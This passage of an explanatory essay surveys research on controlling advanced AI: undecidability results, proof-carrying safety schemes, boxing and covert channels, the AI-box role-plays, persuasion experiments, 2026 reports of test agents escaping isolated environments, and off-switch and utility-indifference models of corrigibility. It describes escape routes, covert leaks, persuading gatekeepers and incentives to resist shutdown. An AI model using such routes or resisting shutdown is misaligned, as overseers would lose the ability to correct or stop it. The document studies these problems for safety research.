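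Fox thinks this misapplies the theorem. Rice's theorem covers only the relation between a program's inputs and outputs, not how the program gets from one to the other. Some facts about how a program works are easy to decide. For example, you can find out how many internal states a Turing machine has by counting them. Two programs could give the same brilliant answers, one within a second and the other after a billion years. Their inputs and outputs match, so they share every property the theorem covers, but few people would call the slow one intelligent. If intelligence depends partly on speed, as Fox conjectures, then Rice's theorem does not show that it is undecidable, though nobody has proved that it is decidable either.

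Fox grants that containment is undecidable if it depends only on a system's outputs. But he would also require that a contained system leak nothing while it works. For instance, it should not write a secret into memory that somebody could read, even if it then erases the secret. He thinks it is an open question whether this stricter property is decidable, though he suspects it is not. The stricter definition probably makes little difference, because the HaltHarm argument does not rely on Rice's theorem. A program that runs T without leaking anything and then prints a secret is contained only if T never stops, so a perfect test for containment would again solve the halting problem.

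Rice's theorem matters less for recognising a superintelligence than it may seem to, because people normally judge ability by testing. You can notice that a program keeps beating you at chess without having a method that works on every possible program. Tests can go wrong if a system hides what it can do, but that problem would exist even if the theorem were false.

### A checker that may refuse

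The theorem rules out a checker that always finishes, never accepts a harmful program and never refuses a harmless one. A checker that meets only the first two requirements is easy to write. The simplest refuses everything, which is safe but useless. A better one searches for up to an hour for a proof that the program is harmless, and refuses the program if it finds none. It never wrongly accepts HaltHarm, because it refuses whenever it can't prove that T runs forever.

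Suppose there are 1,000 programs, of which 300 are harmful, and the cautious checker sorts them like this:

| | Accepted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Harmless | 200 | 500 | 700 |

The 200 programs that people are allowed to run harm nobody, but people cannot use the other 500 harmless programs, which are five out of every seven harmless ones. Programmers accept a milder form of this trade-off every day, since many programming languages won't run code that fails certain automatic checks, even though some of that code would have worked.

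The checker's usefulness depends on which programs it accepts. If the 200 all run thermostats or play tic-tac-toe, the checker is safe but of little use to anyone who wants a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues expect a similar result. They note that formal verification, the practice of proving that software meets a specification, works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think a system that takes in the state of the world would be far outside that range.

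They may be right, but this is a judgment about engineering, and the theorem does not support it. Engineers wrote seL4, the core of an operating system, in an ordinary general-purpose language and proved important properties of it. They wrote the program and its proof to fit each other, rather than trying to verify an existing program. A developer who wants a safe superintelligence could also choose what to build, and would need only one sufficiently capable program that the checker accepts. Nobody knows whether such a program exists, and an operating-system core is far simpler than anything that could plan a response to an epidemic.

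Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that approximate solutions are possible, with an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". They don't mention that the errors can all be harmless ones, in which the checker refuses something safe. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, accepts the theorem and concludes that people should stop pursuing perfect containment and manage risk instead, for example by monitoring systems as they run and having people review the systems' decisions. That advice is sensible, but it would be equally sensible if the halting problem were solvable, because no one has a definition of harm to put into the checker.

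### "Disobey!" and other arguments from impossibility

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) tries to show that complete control is impossible for each of his four grades of control. Against explicit control, where the machine carries out orders literally, he argues that the order "Disobey!" creates a paradox. If the machine obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order demanded. Either way, there is an order it has failed to follow. He models this on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and on Gödel's proof that some mathematical statements are unprovable.

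The paradox shows that nothing can obey every order that can be put into words. This is true of people and simple machines as well as of a superintelligence, and armies function without solving it. A designer can have the system reply that a contradictory order makes no sense. People lose nothing they need this way, and the order they care about most, "stop", contains no contradiction.

Yampolskiy argues against delegated control, where the machine decides what is good for people. He considers Yudkowsky's version of indirect normativity, in which an AI carries out what a wiser humanity would wish. He argues that the people whose wishes count would then be some distant improved version of humanity, and that people alive today might find those wishes horrifying. This is a serious worry. He also claims that if any ideal adviser's values differ from ours, we are not in control, and if they are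 the same, it is not much use. The second part of this claim is wrong, because a good tax adviser wants what her client wants and is still useful because she knows the tax code.

He treats the two middle grades, implicit and aligned control, as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. But he allows that people could trade some of a system's capability for some control, and that such a system could "still be very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". This considerable concession from someone arguing for impossibility comes close to the case for limited AI.

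Yampolskiy also collects impossibility results from other fields, including control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. A system is controllable only if input signals can move it into every possible configuration, and observable only if its internal state can be inferred from its outputs. Many systems lack one or both of these properties. He also cites the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who pointed out that a device that corrects its own errors can never be perfect, because it must deviate before it can correct. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heat only after the room has become too cold.

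Yet thermostats keep rooms comfortable. People also don't need to be able to put an AI system into every possible configuration, only into a safe one, such as off. A theorem about perfect regulation would count against practical control only if small errors were disastrous, as Yampolskiy believes. A result he quotes from Roger Conant and Ashby is harder to dismiss. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator of a system must contain a model of that system. This suggests people would have trouble steering a mind they cannot model, although stopping it might take much less understanding.

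Haider adds an argument from Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that everything it proves is true. Suppose an AI called Deep Thought 1.0 acts only when it can prove that the results will be good. Before switching on a more powerful successor, Deep Thought 2.0, it would try to prove that the successor's reasoning is always reliable, but Löb's theorem is an obstacle to such a proof. This is a real problem for a system that is supposed to improve itself many times and verify each new version. It matters less if every version has to submit each proof to the same simple checker, because then nobody has to trust the successor's reasoning. People would still have to trust the checker, as mathematicians already trust the basic rules of arithmetic.

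The most practical argument in Yampolskiy's collection needs almost no mathematics. Even if a company proved that its system was safe, somebody could steal the code, remove the safeguards and give copies to everyone, or another group could build an equally capable system without safeguards. Proving that one system is safe therefore doesn't ensure that others can be contained.

### Making the machine supply the proof

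Some researchers propose using mathematics to keep control of a superintelligence, rather than to argue that control is impossible. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) start from the observation that no machine, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. They also rely on the fact that a proof can be very easy to check even when it is extremely hard to find. A complete checker for Metamath, a widely used proof language, takes about 300 lines of code. People could understand all of it and use it to check a superintelligence's proof, even if the proof ran to a million pages and nobody could follow it.

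They propose that AI systems learn how to do a task and then write ordinary software that does it. People, with help from AI, specify what the software must never do. An AI then writes the software and a proof that it meets the specification. Computer scientists call the result proof-carrying code, an idea that George Necula developed in the 1990s. The computer checks the proof first and runs the code only if the proof is valid.

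This is the cautious checker from the example of the 1,000 programs, except that whoever wants to run the software must find the proof. The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues does not affect it, because a program that nobody can prove safe doesn't run.

To deal with the stolen code, Tegmark and Omohundro also want AI chips to run only code with a valid proof, and DNA synthesis machines to accept only orders with a proof of safety. Chips could also require a steady supply of short-lived digital tokens, so that a regulator could shut down every system that depended on them by no longer issuing tokens. But this would require a worldwide standard and tamper-proof hardware, and it would not affect the ordinary chips that people already own.

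They call their approach the only path to controllable AI, and base this partly on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a theory can be proved from that theory. If a safety property has no proof, they reason, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful enough adversary may find it. But the violation might occur only in a mathematical model that does not match the actual machine, or it might take longer to carry out than the universe will last. A proof might also exist without anyone having found it. Still, people without a proof have to rely on other evidence, which a clever adversary might be able to fake.

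The programme depends on AI becoming very good at finding proofs. In 2022 the best system could prove 82.6 per cent of a large collection of Metamath theorems, and Tegmark and Omohundro expected rapid progress. AI has since become much better at mathematics, as GPT-6 Astra's score on the hardest FrontierMath problems shows. This makes the programme look more promising than it did in 2023. But those problems are already stated precisely, while proving that software is safe first requires deciding exactly what to prove.

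Another difficulty is that the verified systems would generally not be neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro say this is because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy proofs. They hope to use networks for learning and then extract what the networks have learned as readable code, which they think should run just as well because a network's advantage is in learning. People have done this for some things, such as the laws of motion, but nobody has written ordinary code that holds a conversation as well as a language model. Tegmark and Omohundro also worry that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might already have to be as intelligent as a human, which some researchers think would be too late.

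### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose seventeen authors include Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro, proposes a broader version of the programme that does not require anyone to take the network apart. Every powerful system would come with a numerical safety guarantee made up of three parts. A world model describes what the system's actions would cause, a safety specification states which results are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. For an insulin pump, the world model might describe how insulin changes a patient's blood sugar, and the specification might set a minimum blood sugar level. The verifier would then check the pump's doses, whether or not anyone understood the software that chose them.

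The guarantee could be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than a certainty, and Bengio's organisation LawZero is working towards one of this kind. Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone will never be enough. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison supports having a theory, but a superintelligence might look for weak points in its safeguards, unlike a river flowing under a bridge.

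Sceptics doubt that anyone can write the specification. Yampolskiy quotes one who calls a mathematical definition of friendliness "an impossible dream", and two magazine editors who argue that better software or faster computers will not solve ethical problems. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that many useful specifications are simple, such as requiring valid credentials to get into a computer. Meeting that one would greatly improve on today's security, but a system could meet it and still get in by talking an employee into handing over her password.

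Another problem is that a proof applies to a mathematical description, which the physical system may not match. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack where someone adds a tiny component to a chip during manufacture. A rare instruction slowly charges the component until it opens a back door. Every proof about the chip's design would still be valid, but the manufactured chip would not match that design. Tegmark and Omohundro propose provably secure manufacturing and better sensors, both of which would need their own proofs.

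Dalrymple and colleagues take up the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. They reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, and give a simple formula for doing so. If the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, then a system that is provably safe within the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

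$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If the chance of error is one in a million per step, this guarantees a 99.9 per cent chance of staying safe over a thousand steps, but only about 37 per cent over a million. The guarantee is valid, but over a long period it may be too weak to be useful.

They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument is clever but unconvincing, because an attacker needs to find only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, whereas a verifier has to cover everything that might go wrong. Their last reply is better. Every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets other people inspect those assumptions.

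People are the hardest thing to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. They suggest listing a range of things people might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case. This should work well for a self-driving car, because a pedestrian can only move so fast, but it works badly for a system that gives advice. There is almost no limit to what a person might do after reading a paragraph, so a verifier that allowed for all of it would have to reject nearly every paragraph.

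## Could it be locked in a box?

A good box would work whatever the program inside it tried to do, so its builders don't have to prove that the program is harmless. The theorem that no procedure can recognise every harmful program therefore doesn't rule out boxing. But the builders do need to know every way the program could affect the outside world.

Most proposals combine isolated hardware, restricted inputs and outputs, human gatekeepers and regular resets. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong describes an extreme form of isolation, with the computer buried in a concrete bunker, inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals and is surrounded by high explosives that a guard can set off. The system has little or no control over moving parts, so it cannot start manufacturing things. Armstrong prefers crude barriers to clever ones because a superintelligence might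 hack an advanced electronic lock but could not break down a wall without limbs.

The operators also decide what goes in and what comes out. They might type in one question at a time and accept only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" as answers. Armstrong expects limits on input to help less than limits on output, because people would not know how much any question had revealed to the AI.

Gatekeepers read the output and decide whether to act on it, and whether the system should ever have more access. A reset wipes the system's memory after each run so it cannot carry a plan from one conversation to the next. The reset has to cover everywhere the system could have stored information for later runs, including the low-level software inside the machine's components.

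### From confined programs to confined minds

The problem is older than most of the worry about superintelligence. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could safely use someone else's program on private data. Suppose a firm uses an outside program to work out its taxes. The program might save the firm's figures in a file that its owner can open later, or encode a few digits in the bill. It might also vary how hard it works the computer, so that another program on the same machine could read the changes in speed as a code. Lampson called paths like this last one, which nobody intended for communication, covert channels. He pointed out that any effect on the machine, however small, could carry a message.

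Lampson considered forbidding a confined program to call any other program, but found this "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed instead that the program should keep no memory between uses, and that the customer should fix everything the program could otherwise vary, such as the bill and its speed. That might mean deliberately slowing the program down. A customer who found this too expensive could accept a small leak and limit its size. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel for leaks in even a moderately complex system.

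His leaky program has an accomplice outside who knows the code and is waiting for the message. A boxed AI may have no accomplice, so unless it can take over an outside machine, it has to influence the people who read its output. This makes the permitted channel at least as dangerous as the hidden ones.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered creating AI inside a simulated world, where it could act freely while people watched and decided whether to let it into ours. Ideally the simulation would be leakproof, but Chalmers concluded, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes, that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". Anyone who watches the simulation receives information from it, which may change what they do. If no information came out, the box would be safe, but its owners would learn nothing from it.

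Chalmers also worried about what a boxed system could learn about people. A superintelligence that had read human writing could work out how to make the people watching want to release it, so he wanted boxed systems to know as little as possible about us. Today's language models fail this condition because they learn from human writing. He still thought simulated worlds were worth using for early systems, which people could study for a while before they became too clever to contain. He thought that switching off the simulated minds would be a form of genocide if they were conscious, and suggested running them more slowly instead.

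According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Yampolskiy proposed ways in 2012 to limit communication between the system and its operators so that even a superintelligence could not trick an operator into doing something dangerous. One would restrict the system to answering a small number of multiple-choice questions.

The same year, Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a longer analysis that treats the box as a first layer that developers can combine with other methods. Apart from limits on output, they rate resets as the most useful way to restrict what a boxed system knows and communicates. Nested simulated computers rank next, since a system that breaks out of one is still inside another, and limits on input rank last.

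Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, discuss a more ordinary use for a box, testing a system whose abilities nobody yet knows. They imagine a very intelligent system that learns to play Super Mario Brothers for the highest possible score. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them run their own code, and the system could use such a bug to set its score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number the game can store. It might then look for faults in the computer running the game, in case it could store a larger number there. It could end up controlling a server even though its only goal was a high score.

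Developers have to test a system to find out whether it is dangerous, but a dangerous system could cause harm during the tests. Babcock and colleagues want a container that blocks unplanned communication channels, protects the test records from the system, lets researchers repeat a test exactly, and restores the hardware afterwards. It should also contain tripwires that the system can neither remove nor examine. Any component may have an undiscovered fault, so they recommend several layers with alarms, which would give developers time to shut the system down before it got through the next layer. In 2016 no available software met all their requirements, though they thought developers could build a suitable container mostly from existing techniques.

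Armstrong has less faith in tripwires that rely on bait, such as a file of fake passwords. He thinks bait could expose a system early in its development but would be almost useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise the trap.

### How much a yes-or-no answer can carry

Suppose the operators of a boxed system ask it whether to test drug A or drug B, after checking that both are safe to test. The answer selects between two outcomes, and people have already approved both, so the worst the system can do is waste a trial. Each further yes-or-no answer doubles the number of possible sequences. A hundred answers can distinguish

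$$2^{100} \approx 1.27 \times 10^{30}$$

outcomes. Nobody could approve all of these in advance. At a billion a second, it would take about 40 trillion years.

The same doubling makes the answers useful, because twenty of them are enough to pick one compound from a list of a million. But somebody has to write the list, and explaining why that compound should work would take far more answers. If the system had only 1,024 words to choose from, each word would take ten yes-or-no answers, so a 300-word explanation would take 3,000.

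Small additions to the permitted replies matter more than they seem to. With "undetermined" as a third option, a hundred answers can distinguish about $5 \times 10^{47}$ outcomes. A probability with three significant figures carries roughly as much information as ten yes-or-no answers, although Armstrong notes that the operators might then need fewer follow-up questions. Timing can carry information too. If the system could choose among a thousand distinguishable delays, the delay before each "yes" would carry about ten times as much information as the "yes" itself. Lampson's remedy would work here, since the operators could release every answer on a schedule they set themselves.

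These figures measure how much a system can communicate, which is only loosely related to how much harm it can do. A single wrong answer could be disastrous if the question is whether a new virus is safe to release. But a hundred answers form one long message only if the system can coordinate them. Resetting the system after each answer makes that harder, though the next question will often reveal the previous answer.

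Babcock and colleagues think limiting a system to multiple-choice answers would stop it from persuading people to release it, but would also make it much less useful and harder to develop. They call a precaution "heavy" if it severely hinders developers' work or the system's performance, as this one would, and "light" if it takes developers about as much effort as using a software library. Most people who want a superintelligence would also want to talk to it.

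### Yudkowsky's role-plays

If the system can hold a conversation, keeping it in the box depends on the gatekeeper, the person who could let it out. In 2002 Yudkowsky began testing this with people who could not imagine anything an AI could say that would make them release it. He played the AI, a sceptic played the gatekeeper, and they talked by text for at least two hours.

A later player summarises the rules in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. The person playing the AI may not offer real bribes or make real threats, though threats within the story are allowed. A release counts only if the gatekeeper agrees to it knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking them into it does not count. The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking until the time is up.

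Yudkowsky staked $10 on the first game and $20 on the second, and both gatekeepers let him out. People then offered thousands of dollars to see whether he could do it to them. He played three more games for higher stakes and reports that he won the first and lost the other two, for a total of three wins in five. He then stopped because he did not like who he became when he started to lose.

The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, and nobody has published the transcripts. Yudkowsky did not want people to read them and decide that they would have resisted the particular argument he used. His only hint is that he used no special trick and "just did it the hard way".

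He calls the results strictly anecdotal, but they count against the claim that text alone cannot persuade a person who has firmly decided to refuse. If another human can sometimes do it in two hours, it would be rash to assume that a superintelligence could not.

The games are much weaker evidence of how often gatekeepers would fail. Even if the five players had been a random sample, three losses in five games would fit a true failure rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The players were volunteers with an unusual interest in the question, and releasing a pretend AI did no damage. The gatekeeper who lost the third game later wrote that he had been indifferent to the money, still supports boxing, and doubts Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious motive to win. Real guards would have such a motive. But a real AI could offer them real benefits, such as a treatment for a guard's sick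 child, and no rule would stop it from bribing or threatening the guard.

Other people have since repeated the game with mixed results. One reported three wins and three losses playing the AI. Without transcripts, researchers cannot tell which arguments worked or train gatekeepers to resist them.

The rules also describe a poor box, because one person has sole power to release the system and must keep listening to it. A laboratory could let its gatekeepers walk away and require several to agree before anyone opened the box. If three gatekeepers judged independently and each had a 60 per cent chance of giving in, all three would give in about 22 per cent of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, because an argument that convinces one person is more likely to convince the next.

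### Experiments on persuasion

There is now better evidence of how persuasive AI is, although it doesn't come from gatekeepers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans before collecting the data. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Each then discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with a randomly assigned person or AI system that tried to win them over, and rated it again. The researchers did not reveal which partners were human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

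| Human persuaders | Points gained over the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and looked at what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Their scores rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none was higher than the AI average.

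In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group. People who had talked to professional canvassers, from a firm that used to raise money for the same charity, gave 6.6 pence more.

The most useful result for designing a box is that the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in about a minute and a half. With them, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell which partners were making things up.

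Limiting output, as Armstrong recommended, makes existing systems less persuasive even when they can still write freely within the limit. It is much less clear whether this would work on a superintelligence, which might choose its fifty words far better than any debater could.

The participants were paid volunteers with no duty to resist, and a shift of about 13 points on a policy question is a much smaller change than breaking a firm rule at work. A gatekeeper would also know that she was talking to an AI, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. This fading would do little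 to make a box safer, because a gatekeeper who changes her mind a month after opening it may be too late to contain the AI.

### Faulty boxes, or boxes that nobody maintains

In 2026, AI systems being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside computers from environments meant to be isolated, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

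Perhaps the companies set up these environments badly and could fix them. Babcock and colleagues had described much of what a better container needs ten years earlier. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* found that almost nobody had yet worked on stopping an AI from hacking its way out, but predicted that ordinary computer security tools would reduce the risk substantially. Lampson thought that the channels out of an operating system were surprisingly numerous but finite, so engineers could list them and block each one. On this view, each escape adds a channel to the list. The failures of 2026 do not rule out that a carefully built box could have held the same systems.

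Ordinary institutions may not maintain good boxes, even for systems well below superintelligence. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues feared that competitive projects would find the strictest proposals too burdensome. They noted that developers may connect an isolated computer to something else to get around a technical problem. They expected research at the time to use only light precautions, which they thought would probably be too weak for a system that could improve itself.

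Commercial pressure also grows as systems improve, because a more capable system is worth more to customers who can talk to it and connect it to their own software. Babcock and colleagues argued that, past some level of intelligence, nobody should let an untrusted system hold two-way conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. A company that took the advice literally would have to withdraw its main product.

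OpenAI had another failure after the July attack on Hugging Face. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) describes an agent that got past the limits on its internet access during training on 20 September. The company noticed, stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models. That is how a tripwire should work, and it is some evidence that companies can learn. But the failure happened about ten weeks after the first one, at a rich company that was under public scrutiny and had strong reasons to be careful.

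Both explanations can be true. Each fault may be fixable, while new ones keep appearing because engineers change the software, staff leave and deadlines approach. Yampolskiy quotes a judgement that most researchers think confinement "is impossible to successfully maintain", and maintenance does seem to be the harder part. The events of 2026 fit this pattern of recurring faults somewhat better than a few isolated mistakes, at least for companies that compete to release products. Stronger outside pressure could change that, since firms in other dangerous industries accept expensive precautions when inspectors can close them down.

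A few years of published records on escapes would help show whether better engineering can contain AI systems. It would suggest so if escapes became rarer while systems grew more capable and companies tested them just as often. If companies kept fixing one fault only to find another, it would be hard to trust them with a more capable system.

Companies could also test a box before relying on it. Babcock and colleagues suggest putting a human security researcher in the AI's position to see whether she can get out. An escape would show that the box is not good enough, but a failed attempt would show only that it held one expert for the length of the test. That is weak evidence that it would hold a much more capable system, which might have years to look for a way out.

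## Could people keep the power to correct it or switch it off?

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subordinate by "turning off the power at strategic moments". This works well for a machine that can't interfere. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which doesn't know people can shut it down and can't prevent it. Whether people can shut down an agent that understands its situation and can act in the world depends partly on the agent's goals. Staying on helps with most goals, so such an agent has a reason to prevent shutdown. It could do this without tampering with the switch, by copying itself to another server, offering the operator something to leave it on, or hiding whatever would have led the operator to turn it off.

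Researchers therefore look for designs that would not interfere with being switched off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four requirements for a corrigible system. It must tolerate or help attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It must repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also make sure that people can still correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems.

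Soares and colleagues think that penalising each kind of misbehaviour would fail to keep an AI open to correction. A system penalised for deception would still gain from its programmers' false beliefs, so it would have a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather build a system that never has a reason to resist correction.

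### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, propose to remove the reason by making the system unsure what people want. Their game has one person and one robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action and has three options:

1. It can act at once, bypassing the switch.
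2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. If it acts at once, it can expect

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-20) = 4.$$

If it defers to a person who always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so it can expect

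$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8.$$

The robot leaves the switch alone because the human's decision gives it information about whether its action would be good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is a perfect judge, deferring to her is never worse than acting without asking or switching itself off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad.

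Real judges make mistakes. If the person errs with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.2 \times 20 \times e = 8 - 12e.$$

This is more than 4 only while $e$ is below one third. In general, suppose the action gains $G$ with probability $p$ and otherwise loses $L$. If acting is better than doing nothing, deferring is better still as long as

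$$e < \frac{(1-p)L}{pG + (1-p)L}.$$

With the same gain and loss, the robot becomes much less tolerant of mistakes as it grows more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring wins if the judge errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

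A superintelligence would usually be more certain than its overseers, and often it would be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child should not have an off switch. If people understood a superintelligence's plans about as well as a toddler understands driving, even a system acting only in their interest would have reason to ignore their orders to stop.

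Whether that would be bad for people depends on whether the robot's confidence is justified. Suppose the judge errs 5 per cent of the time and the robot is 99 per cent sure. If it is right to be that sure, the person loses about 0.3 points on average when it defers. If the true probability is only 80 per cent, she is 3.4 points worse off when it acts at once than when it defers. People need an off switch most when a system is overconfident, but in this game an overconfident system has too little reason to leave the switch alone.

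Higher stakes make a robot more likely to defer to people, provided it recognises them. If the bad outcome were worth −500 instead of −20, a robot that was 99 per cent sure would still defer to someone who erred a third of the time. But designers can't simply make the robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more doubt than its evidence justifies becomes less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

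The result also depends on how simple the game is. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that it assumes the game happens only once, the person is rational and asking her has no downside, and shows that small changes to these assumptions can produce a robot that does not defer. When the robot is 99 per cent confident, for instance, asking even a perfect judge adds only 0.2 points, so a short delay could outweigh the benefit of asking her. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the system each know things the other does not, and giving either of them more information can make the system defer less.

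### Errors it cannot see, and doubts that run out

The game also assumes that the robot considers the true value of each action possible. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming mistake breaks this assumption. A system chooses between a cautious action worth 1 and a bold action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. A correctly programmed system would learn from her orders. But one time in ten, the program has a plus sign where it needs a minus, so the system believes the bold action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so no order from her can make the cautious action look better, even though the system is still unsure and still treats her orders as evidence.

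In half of these faulty cases the bold action loses the person 50, an average loss of 2.5 over all cases. She can never gain more than 2, so she should expect to lose whatever she orders. Adding a shutdown order doesn't help if the system may weigh it against its own calculations. Carey then considers a system whose code forces it to stop when the person tells it to. She can order the cautious action and shut the system down if it disobeys, which gives her an average gain of 0.9. But if a faulty system can reach its goal while avoiding the point where the order works, it will do so, and the losses return.

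Carey wants a shutdown module small enough for people to verify. Even if much of the system's other code is wrong, the system should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. People then wouldn't have to get the whole system right, but they would still have to make sure it had no incentive to remove the module, and a system with a faulty goal might well have one.

Yudkowsky makes a different objection in *Fully updated deference*. Suppose a system is unsure which of three sets of values is correct and believes that people know. When they try to switch it off, it learns that it has probably been pursuing the wrong set, and it might let them. But it may decide that it would do better to avoid the shutdown, learn everything it can from people's behaviour, and then act on its conclusions. After that, it would learn nothing new from their objections. If the system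 can foresee this, it already has a reason to stay on.

If the system's method of learning people's values were right, it would end up with the right values and people would hardly need the switch. If the method were wrong, the system could study all the evidence, reach the wrong conclusion and no longer see any reason to defer to people. Designers might try to make it believe that it can't learn what people value by watching them, but then it would also have no reason to treat their pressing the switch as evidence of what they want.

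*Fully updated deference is not a strong argument* replies that the problem should not count heavily against building uncertain systems, though it does not claim that the approach will work. In a comment on the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says that uncertainty alone does not keep a system correctable once it has seen all the evidence. Designers would still need a method that eventually teaches the system the right values, and many researchers began studying corrigibility because they hoped to avoid needing one. Uncertainty might make a system easier to correct while it is learning. How long that would last is unclear, but a superintelligence would probably learn quickly.

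### Making the system indifferent

Another approach is to make the system indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An AI that minds being destroyed has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard, but an AI that is indifferent to the explosion does not.

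Soares and colleagues work this out for an agent that acts once, sees whether people have pressed the button, and then acts again. The programmers write one utility function, $U_N$, for normal work, and another, $U_S$, that rewards shutting down. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will try to prevent the press. If it is too high, the agent will try to get itself switched off, perhaps by doing something alarming. So they add a correction $f$, which depends on the agent's first action $a_1$:

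$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1].$$

The correction makes the agent expect the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button. The agent shuts down when told to and won't give up any of its normal utility just to make a press more or less likely. But Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in this approach.

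The agent has no incentive to make sure that the things it builds will also stop. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and it would take a little extra work to make the machines halt when somebody presses the button. The agent won't do that work, because the correction makes up for whatever it loses under $U_S$ when the machines keep running.

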